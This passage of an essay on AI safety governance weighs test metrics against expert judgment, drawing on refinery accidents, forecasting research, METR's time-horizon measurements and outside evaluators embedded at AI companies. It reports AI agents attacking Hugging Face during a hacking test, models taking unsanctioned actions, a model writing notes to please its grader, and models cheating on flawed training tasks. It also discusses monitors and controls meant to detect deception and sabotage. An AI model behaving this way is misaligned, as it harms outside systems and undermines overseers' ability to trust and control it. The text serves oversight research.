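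OpenAI had even less idea of the scale of its own incident, and here too the clearest failure was that nobody had counted what the agents were doing. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a total of six days of investigation at the company on METR's behalf. People had believed that one or two agents attacked Hugging Face. The investigators found that about 700 had, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files while trying to get past a hacking test, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

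The British institute did record such behaviour in its own hacking tests, where it deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. It documented 19 unsanctioned actions, most by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

### Low risk in August and fear in November

The incidents had left Anthropic less certain about its models, so its August risk report rated misalignment risk "low" instead of "very low". In November, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

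The August rating does not contradict what staff told Mills. Anthropic's report covered the models it had in mid-July, including Model 2, which staff already used heavily but which the company had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mills's sources were talking about unreleased models in November, after breakthroughs that had shocked researchers. They were also answering a different question, since a model might be unlikely to cause a catastrophe while a company uses it internally under close monitoring, and still be unsafe to release to the public.

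Named researchers had spoken out earlier, in September. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives and senior researchers tone this down in the press but express fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Fortune (2026) quoted another researcher as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". These statements came less than a month after the risk report, but they were mostly about future models, so someone could share the fear and still accept the rating.

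Mills's article supports the thesis most strongly where it reports that some employees thought their executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks and feared they would put profit first. If the employees were right, the judgment of people close to the models had too little influence. But they blamed commercial pressure rather than metrics, and their worries rested partly on measurement, since the sources told Mills that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

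Both companies had also held back to some extent. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. An Anthropic spokesperson pointed Mills to a delay in pretraining a new model, which had allowed more time for security. The article therefore partly supports the claim that judgment lacks influence, but offers no evidence that measurement is the reason. It also does not show how common the fears are, because people who talk to a reporter about safety are likely to be more worried than their colleagues.

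### Hindsight and missing cases

Warnings look clearer after a disaster. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how a historical conflict had ended thought that ending had been more likely all along. The refinery had already had several fatal accidents, so "Texas City kills someone" was a fairly safe prediction, though it now sounds prophetic. It also did not identify which tower to watch. To judge how much weight the warning deserved, we would need to know how often managers at other refineries wrote something similar and no explosion followed.

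Choosing cases by their outcome can also make a useful metric look useless. Imagine 1,000 refineries, of which 800 have good injury rates and 200 have poor ones. Over a decade, eight refineries with good rates and four with poor rates explode. Investigators who studied only the explosions would find good injury rates behind two-thirds of them, and might conclude that the rates were useless or even misleading. Yet the refineries with good rates were half as likely to explode as those with poor rates.

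The Baker panel partly avoided this problem by examining all five of BP's American refineries, including the four where the explosion had not happened, and it found serious deficiencies at all of them. The findings therefore did not depend entirely on knowing which refinery had exploded, although the panel did know what kind of failure to look for. People also could not have predicted which refinery would explode from serious deficiencies alone, because all five had them. A better test of the injury rate would also include companies with good rates and sound equipment, which investigators have little reason to visit.

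AI companies also have successes that attract little attention. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They took this as a sign that it was learning to please its grader, and discarded three days of training. Nobody knows what would have happened if they had kept that training. A count of failures leaves out cases like this one.

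Sometimes measurement corrected a mistaken judgment. In July, Anthropic thought the hacking incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model had decided to stop. Researchers then restarted the models from various points in the transcripts, sometimes after changing the evidence. Clearer evidence that the surroundings were real had little effect on Mythos 5's behaviour until it became unambiguous. The research model kept attacking in most of its reruns, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

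Human reviewers made a similar mistake during training. Automated monitors flagged some training tasks as flawed, for instance because a model could cheat on them. In some cases reviewers wrongly dismissed these warnings as false alarms, and the flawed tasks stayed in use for longer than they should have. Anthropic suspects that flaws of this kind contributed to the incidents.

The August risk report disclosed another failure caused by too little measurement. For eleven months, Anthropic had left its biological-weapons filters off in about 133 million conversations with contractors who help train its models. Its February report had not considered this route to misuse. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web. Staff who read several dozen transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic said discovering the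 gap made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about.

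## The case for measuring more and trusting judgment less

Anthropic would probably have discovered its missing biological-weapons filters within days if someone had routinely counted the conversations that passed through them. Failures like this suggest that safety organisations measure too little, and perhaps that the judgment they might be losing was never very good. Psychologists have compared expert judgment with formulas since the 1950s, mostly on questions whose answers later became known, and the formulas have usually been more accurate.

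### Formulas against experts

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with predictions by simple formulas. The studies covered outcomes such as academic success and violence. The formulas used only part of the information the judges had, yet they were more accurate in almost every case (Kahneman and Klein, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, 2009).

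*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a much larger review, pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Each study compared people who combined the evidence in their heads with a fixed rule for combining it. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, while people did substantially better in only 6–16%. The rules kept their advantage even when the judges were experienced.

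A 10% advantage is modest, and in about half of the studies neither method was clearly better. But even when the two perform about equally well, the rule is the better choice because it costs less to use and outsiders can check it.

People predict less accurately than formulas partly because they are inconsistent. Lewis Goldberg gave 29 clinicians the personality-test profiles of 861 patients and asked whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he then built a formula that predicted the clinician's verdicts from the test's 11 scales. On new patients, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on.

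This is less strange than it sounds. Suppose a clinician's verdict *J* is the sum of *M*, the result of the clinician's usual way of weighing the scales, and a random wobble that has nothing to do with the truth *T*. Then

corr(J, T) = corr(M, T) × sd(M) / sd(J)

where sd is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. The wobble makes *J* more spread out than *M*, so the last fraction is below 1. If *M* has a correlation of 0.5 with the truth and the fraction is 0.8, the clinician's verdicts have a correlation of only 0.4. The formula removes the wobble and gets back to 0.5. A committee that would rate the same risk "low" on Monday and "very low" on Friday has the same problem, and a written scoring rule would help.

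However, somebody had to choose which facts went into the formulas. Meehl himself gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a particular evening. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should overrule it. A qualitative shift in AI would be a similar reason to overrule a formula, but people who are free to do so tend to find such reasons too often.

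### Experts on world affairs

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) examines judgments closer to those strategists make. Over about two decades, Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. A typical question asked how likely something was to stay the same, increase or decrease. The average expert was roughly as accurate as someone who gave each of the three outcomes an equal chance, and less accurate than simple rules that extended recent trends. About 15% of the events that experts had called impossible or nearly impossible happened anyway.

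Experts who drew on many ideas and often qualified their views did better than those who explained everything with one big theory. Nobody could have known this without measuring their performance.

Judging whether AI's main danger has shifted looks much more like answering Tetlock's questions than like making a diagnosis, so his results count against relying on strategic judgment. They are weaker evidence against people's ability to notice rare changes, because a forecaster can score well without ever noticing one.

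Suppose a major shift happens in one year out of 20. One forecaster always predicts no change. Another correctly predicts half of the shifts but also predicts a shift in 10% of the years without one. The table shows the averages these invented numbers imply over 20 years.

| | Always predicts no change | Tries to spot shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Years called correctly | 19 | 17.6 |
| Shifts missed | 1 | 0.5 |
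| False alarms | 0 | 1.9 |

The first forecaster is more accurate, at 95% against 88%. But the second is more useful if missing a shift does more than 3.8 times as much harm as a false alarm. The ratio is surely higher for a danger that could kill a great many people. This only holds if the second forecaster catches half of the shifts, and Tetlock's results give little reason to assume that.

### Waiting times in England and Scotland

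In the early 2000s, the government stopped trusting professionals in English hospitals to set their own priorities. The health service set maximum waiting times and published star ratings of hospitals, and chief executives who missed the targets could lose their jobs. Scotland had a similar health service but did not adopt these ratings and penalties.

*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), by Carol Propper and colleagues, compared waiting times in England with those in Scotland. Waiting times in England fell relative to Scotland's. The paper found no sign that English hospitals had achieved this by neglecting less closely monitored care, or that patients left hospital in worse health. Multitask theory allows for this result if the hospitals had slack, or if the measured and unmeasured work did not compete much.

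There was also cheating, as Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood documented in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). Hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but in an independent survey only 77% of patients said they had. Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost vision over two years.

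Propper's averages could easily miss serious harm to patients at one eye clinic, so both accounts may be right. The targets look like a success to me only in that they cut waits, which patients cared about directly.

A test score for an AI model is much further from what people care about than a hospital measure is, and if a company games the score, there may be no group like patients who could be surveyed as a check.

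### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People can also be wrong about their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a trial METR published in 2025, found that developers wrongly believed AI was speeding them up. The trial covered 16 developers and 246 tasks, in software projects the developers had worked on for an average of five years. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task.

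Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut that time by 20%, but it had actually increased it by 19%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40%. Only timing the tasks revealed the slowdown that both the developers and the experts had missed.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a follow-up in which developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

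People also kept citing the original result. When heavy users at Anthropic reported in late 2025 that AI had doubled their productivity, a commenter in *wunan's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, replied, "I basically just don't believe it", and cited the trial. It was reasonable to doubt self-reports, but the trial had tested tools from early 2025. By autumn 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that AI made their own work about 12 times faster. Cotra noted that this was surprisingly close to the tenfold increase in research labour implied by a rough calculation from METR's benchmark estimate. Both figures are very uncertain, but they suggest that a careful measurement can become a poor guide within a year or two, even while people still cite it against newer reports.

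### One number that changed strategic views

METR's time horizon is probably the best example of a metric that improved strategic thinking. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the metric, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of around 110 minutes, and the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

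Before the METR chart, it was hard to settle whether AI was improving fast, because each benchmark had its own scale and soon became too easy. It put models from several years on one scale. According to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, the chart became a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large review of the science.

It also informed strategic judgment by leading people to change their minds. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August (ryan_greenblatt, 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*). GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. The doubling time had fallen to about 135 days, from 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, so Greenblatt concluded that progress was somewhat but not dramatically faster than before.

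The trend deserves more trust than any single estimate, as one of the paper's main authors explained in a note published by METR (2026). Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 2 hours to over 20, and the author had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. But the suite covered such a wide range of task lengths that errors of this size hardly affected the slope of the trend.

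*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the reanalysis. However, one plausible systematic error in the human task times shifted the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. With a doubling time of seven months, that error would change the date at which models reach a given horizon by about eight months, which matters little for planning over the next decade but a lot for a release decision.

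Even the slope is harder to interpret than it looks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refits the data with a more flexible curve and finds that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI developers than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

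Other critics object to what people infer from the graph. *How to game the METR plot* points out that leading models in 2025 had time horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could train for them, perhaps without meaning to. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* warns that flawed research can win over experts if it has "a sheen of rigor" and fits a story they already accept. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of the graph with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a serious problem for anyone who used the graph to predict when AI would replace researchers, though it doesn't show that METR measured its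 tasks wrongly, because real work is messier than those tasks.

Longer tasks would fix the saturation of METR's older suite, but METR has to pay people to do them. If horizons double every seven months, paying one person to attempt a task of the right length costs about 3.3 times as much each year. According to the METR author's note, most of the longer tasks already relied on estimated times.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with a larger range of tasks. Some are more open-ended, and some would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks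 measure work that used to be left to judgment, but METR needed people's judgment to mark the evaluations.

### A speed-up that surprised the experts

More recently, METR's November estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before contradicted what informed people had expected. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Cotra called the finding the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, and thought it pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected.

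These people were well informed and thought about the question constantly. If they were so wrong, an organisation would be unwise to rely on its senior staff's impressions of the pace of research when it could collect data.

Mowshowitz, though, had expected something like this, because people inside the companies had been saying publicly that progress was speeding up, and Anthropic had already published an estimate of at least 1.5. Believing insiders worked better here than discounting what they said. The forecasts may also have been closer than they seem. If Greenblatt meant the speed-up due to AI alone, his forecast should be compared with a figure below two, since METR attributed only about 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR's ratio also fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

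METR also reached its estimate partly through judgment, so the episode is a good argument for investigating, but it doesn't show that a score is better than the judgment of people who have investigated.

### Judgment that others can check

Cotra had made a related argument in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra's main complaint is that the science of loss-of-control risk is still at an early stage, so nobody's overall verdict deserves much trust. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies report alignment scores, but training may simply have taught their models to do well on those tests. The companies' broader safety claims are too vague for outsiders to verify or disprove.

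Cotra thinks the industry will probably need shared technical standards, enforced on every company. People cannot agree on such standards without knowing how large the risk is now, what each company does about it and how well that works. Independent investigators should therefore produce far more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that investigators were not lying, but could form their own views on the difficult scientific questions.

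Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn enough about each other's methods to try them, which is hard to arrange privately because competitors face social and legal obstacles to sharing details. Outside scientists could join in, and they have less to gain from going faster but would still be harmed by a catastrophe. Readers could also judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to hire an overly friendly one.

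This argument counts strongly against private judgment but only partly supports metrics, because an interview or a close reading of a transcript can also be evidence. Cotra wants investigators to invent many ways of testing hypotheses rather than work through a checklist of a company's claims. METR's investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident came fairly close to this ideal, and included a methods appendix but not the prompts or code.

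METR could publish less of its evidence in the November study of Anthropic. It could say whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they protected. The evidence that remained public was mostly the benchmark trend. A rule that investigators must publish their evidence could therefore make scores more influential simply because companies are more willing to release them than details of how their research works.

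Companies' commercial interests make Cotra's demand more urgent. A company that says a risk is "low" has usually chosen from a range of defensible answers, and it can choose the convenient one without anybody lying. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues found a similar effect in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave pairs of people the same file on a lawsuit, made one the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and offered a reward for guessing what a real judge had awarded. The plaintiffs' guesses were about $18,500 higher than the defendants' when people knew their roles before reading the file, but only about $7,000 higher when they learned them afterwards.

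Those people had a financial incentive to be accurate, and they still read the evidence in their own favour. Staff who assess a model know which answer their employer would prefer before they start. Anthropic's August statement that AI had sped up its research "not yet by a factor of 2" may be an example. Brinsa emphasises that the claim was less certain in the private report, but there is no proof that commercial motives explain the difference.

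Companies can skew measurements too. METR's own estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, so a company that wanted to stay below two could have found a defensible method that kept it there. But if it publishes the method, critics can see that choice and try another, as several did in November, which they can't do when executives settle the question in conversation.

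### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while Gary Klein studied experts who make good decisions under pressure. When they tried to settle their differences in 2009, they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and people must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Feeling confident is not good evidence that either condition holds.

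Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could judge that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the metric, a blood test, came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how, but researchers who questioned them about particular cases identified the cues, including some that had not yet appeared in the medical literature. The researchers then used these cues to train other nurses.

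Kahneman and Klein argue that Tetlock's experts failed because large historical developments are too complex to forecast far ahead, and that long experience of them therefore does not produce skill.

A researcher can be expert at one kind of judgment and not at another. Someone who reads hundreds of transcripts, and soon learns which suspicious runs really were cheating, could become very good at spotting cheating. The same researcher gets no such practice at deciding whether a new model differs in kind from the last one, because such changes are rare and the answer may take years to emerge. Experience of ordinary cases can even be a handicap. Kahneman and Klein mention experienced firefighters in a skyscraper whose steel supports had unexpectedly lost their heat protection, a situation they had not faced before.

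Feedback can also make poor judgment look accurate. An early twentieth-century doctor often predicted correctly which patients would develop typhoid, but he was infecting them himself by examining their tongues without washing his hands. A safety team that decides a model is safe could monitor it less, find fewer problems as a result, and take this as confirmation.

Statistical rules do no better with rare shifts, because they also need past cases. Suppose a company has released 30 models without a catastrophe. If the releases were independent and equally risky, the 95% upper limit on the risk of each would be 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%, which is still high. The calculation also assumes that the next model belongs with the previous 30, and people who suspected a qualitative shift would dispute that. The formulas in Grove's review did not have this problem, because the researchers could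 check them against people whose outcomes they knew.

The case for measurement is strong wherever a question comes up often and someone can find out the answer, such as how much time AI saves or how often a monitor catches cheating. Staff impressions are unlikely to beat good data on these questions. On the largest strategic questions, there is little evidence to support confident experts and no evidence that a formula could replace them.

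The thesis can still make a fairly modest claim. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to recognise that a situation is anomalous as a mark of real expertise. Anthropic's staff did something like this when they noticed a model in training writing notes to an imaginary reviewer. They would have needed tests to find out how dangerous the behaviour was, but no existing score had prompted them to look. If a crowded testing schedule leaves no time for long-range predictions, an organisation may not lose much, but it would lose more if nobody had time to read the transcripts.

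## Ways to give judgment a place beside the tests

Reading transcripts closely enough to notice something odd takes a lot of time and adds little to a count of finished evaluations. An organisation that wants more of this work can change what it rewards, how it schedules staff time, and how it handles concerns once someone has raised them. AI companies have tried several such changes, mostly within the past year, but there is little evidence yet on whether they improve decisions.

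### Careers and calendars

Multitask theory suggests paying flat salaries and not tying promotion to the number of evaluations a researcher delivers. A promotion panel could instead read two or three pieces of someone's work, including at least one about what the team should be testing. In academic science, the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (2013) similarly asks universities and funders to judge what is in a paper rather than which journal published it. Thousands of organisations have signed, but it is much harder to measure whether their panels have changed how they decide.

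The best evidence is the comparison of Howard Hughes scientists with those on NIH grants, but the Hughes scientists had longer funding and more money as well as more lenient reviews. Without counts, senior staff may favour people who share their views when deciding promotions, which is particularly bad when part of the job is to tell senior staff they are wrong. AI companies publish too little about promotion for outsiders to know whether any of them has tried this approach.

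Flat pay would not stop scheduled tests from filling the week, so an organisation may also need to reserve some people for strategic work. In 1947 the US State Department created its Policy Planning Staff under the diplomat George Kennan, so that a few people could think further ahead than the officials who answered the daily cables. The staff later took on writing the secretary's speeches, which roughly fits March and Simon's claim that routine work crowds out planning.

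The Anthropic Institute and METR's workstream on industry-wide risk are the nearest equivalents in AI safety. But people who only do strategy can lose touch with the tests, and the people who read the transcripts are the most likely to notice something new. Freeing a few testers to work on strategy for two months at a time might therefore work better than a permanent strategy group, if managers don't call them back when a launch runs late.

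After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The wait is an experiment in slowing down self-improvement, but staff could also use it to ask what kind of system they have built before capabilities researchers start to depend on it.

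### Arguments that list their own weak points

In a risk report, the writers have to explain how they get from test results to a conclusion. If they also list the weak points in their reasoning, readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the scores and are less likely to mistake a score for safety.

Anthropic's reports provide some evidence that this works. In May, METR (2026) published both its original review of the February section on automated research and an updated review, which anticipated changes to Anthropic's public report. METR promised to update the review again if the final changes affected its opinions. Because Anthropic had put its argument in writing, METR was able to correct the reasoning as well as the numbers.

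Such reports can fail by being too long. The August report is 186 pages long, as ai.rud.is noted. At three minutes a page, reading it takes more than nine hours, so many executives and officials will presumably see only the ratings. A rating of "low" on a summary page omits as much as a score does. Reports can also fail when a company admits a weakness without changing its conclusion, which was one of Mowshowitz's complaints.

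Companies could reduce the second problem by writing down what would make them withdraw a conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for outside audits. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically when an important assumption stopped being true. In a risk report, one assumption might be that no model in internal use is much more capable than those the writers assessed. If the company started using such a model, the rating would lapse, even if the next report was not yet due. Someone would still have to decide what counts as "much more capable", and that person may be busy with the launch.

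### Estimates before discussion

When a committee discusses a risk, the first confident speaker can influence everyone else, and so can a test score at the top of the agenda. The committee can reduce this influence by having each member write down a probability and the reasons for it before the meeting, preferably before seeing the score. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed a formal version, the Delphi method, in the 1950s. Experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own.

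In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had in a year, and let some of them see others' estimates before answering again. Those students' estimates moved closer together, but the group did not become more accurate. A committee whose members saw each other's estimates in this way would feel more certain without having better grounds for it.

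The cost of losing independence is easy to calculate. Suppose each person's error has variance V, and the errors of any two people have correlation *r*. The variance of the average of *n* estimates is

V × (r + (1 − r)/n)

Anthropic surveyed 16 people about Opus 4.6. If their errors were independent and each had variance V, the variance of their average would be V/16. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would be 0.53V, slightly higher than the 0.5V from averaging two independent people.

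Collecting answers privately stops colleagues from influencing each other in discussion, but those who read the same internal messages and own shares in the same company will still make many of the same mistakes. Asking a few outsiders may therefore help more than asking another fifty employees. Averaging can also hide the answer of the one person who has seen something the others have not, so the group should look at the spread of answers and ask the people at both ends to explain theirs.

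### Forecasts with scores

An organisation can go further and check its estimates against what happens. The usual method is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a forecast *f* of a single event, its common form is

B = (f − o)²

where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, someone who gave it a 30% chance scores (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49, and someone who gave it 80% scores 0.04.

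| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |

The score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that the chance is *p* but announces *f*, the score they should expect is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is lowest when *f* equals *p*. Someone who thinks the chance of a serious incident is 30% but reports 10% to please a manager adds 0.04 to the expected score.

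Scored forecasts create a record of judgment that outsiders can check, so officials who distrust a company's experts would no longer have to choose between a test result and an unsupported opinion. They also protect people from hindsight bias. There is reasonable evidence that forecasters can improve. In a tournament run by the US intelligence agencies from 2011, Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues found that about an hour of training in probability made forecasts roughly 10% more accurate. However, most of the questions had answers within a year.

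Publishing forecasts lets readers see how much new evidence changes the forecasters' judgment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published one in August 2026, in which Daniel Kokotajlo, its most bullish forecaster, gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November, after METR found that Anthropic had sped up, all of the contributors thought such AI would probably arrive in 2027. Scoring the forecasts will be harder than comparing them, because the November one assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown and may never get a fair test if companies do slow down.

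Rare events give very slow feedback on forecasts. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 10% a year, and one forecaster says 10% every year while another says 1%. If they are scored by squared error, where lower is better, each year without a catastrophe adds 0.01 to the first forecaster's score and 0.0001 to the second's. The worse forecaster therefore stays ahead until a catastrophe happens, and there is a 53% chance that none happens in the first six years. By then the organisation may have promoted the worse forecaster.

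Teams can get faster feedback by forecasting more ordinary events, such as whether the next model will saturate a test suite or whether an outside reviewer will find a serious mistake in the risk report. But skill at these questions may not carry over to judging whether the main danger has changed. And once managers reward good Brier scores, staff have a reason to avoid any question that won't have a clear answer by the end of the year, which would make the scores another narrow metric. It seems safer to use them as feedback and keep them out of pay reviews.

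### Assessors inside the companies

Outsiders who work inside a company can look at things that nobody sends to a tester. Apollo Research argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, controls and norms as on the model. Examples include whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use a model, and how people respond when a monitor flags something.

METR has the closest arrangement of this kind. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive details but cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the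 company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic wants evaluators to see this material and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions". It also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company published seven principles for outside assessors, one of which gives it time to fix problems before publication. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

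Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). They will ask whether training encourages such attempts, whether tests can elicit them, whether they happen while OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal them. A finished model's test scores could not answer most of these questions. Apollo Research also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits it worked under, so readers should at least learn what the team could not examine.

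Transluce's work bears most directly on the problem of proxies. Its staff will spend six weeks on site examining how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They are there to raise doubts about the tests, which an employee may find awkward when colleagues built them.

Critics doubt this is enough. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the researchers in NPR's report that OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. But he praises the choice of assessors and points out that OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

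The harshest criticism concerns METR's position at Anthropic. Gyges (2026) answers "No" to the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few people and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR's staff would probably have to withdraw if they had to meet the independence rules for accountants. Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Friendships do not break those conditions, but they could easily make evaluators slower to write that they think something is dangerous.

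Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises a different problem, which is how to get useful results from access. An assessor could attend every meeting and still lack a good way to test whether a model is hiding something. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests. Her point is sound, though Hugging Face has an interest here because it is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

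METR's November study of Anthropic illustrates the distinction. METR's researchers had deep access but were still very uncertain about how to interpret much of what they saw, and Anthropic's redactions left readers with METR's conclusions but without most of its best evidence. For readers who already trusted METR, the study was a large improvement on Anthropic's word alone. It does much less for readers who share Gyges's doubts, and Cotra's demand for transparent evidence is meant for them.

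### Auditing a whole company

Brundage and colleagues propose that outsiders routinely assess whole companies, not just their models. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which people examine one part of a system and draw conclusions about all of it. A model may pass every test and still be dangerous because a thief can copy it, or because executives ignore what the testers report. Auditors would examine computer security and how the company uses AI internally and makes safety decisions. They could interview staff and read governance records, and they would choose their own metrics instead of checking the ones the company selected.

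The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues considered this the best of current practice in January 2026. As a near-term goal for the leading developers, they recommend the next level, which gives auditors more access to private information and a fuller view of the company. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

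An audit of this kind would counter the tendency to test only finished models. It could also bring back the problem Power described, since auditors who examine "safety decision-making" may end up checking that a committee met and kept minutes. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". They propose a body to oversee the auditors, like the one for auditors of American public companies, and standard terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. These measures would make auditors more independent but would do less to improve their judgment, which is much harder for an overseer to check than a cooling-off period.

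Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could sell or perform such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They also know better than most people what they cannot see with current access.

### Room to disagree

All these arrangements depend on employees being willing to speak. An assessor learns a lot from interviews, and a risk report can list only the weak points that somebody mentions. At Texas City and NASA, people had raised concerns, but these had too little effect on decisions.

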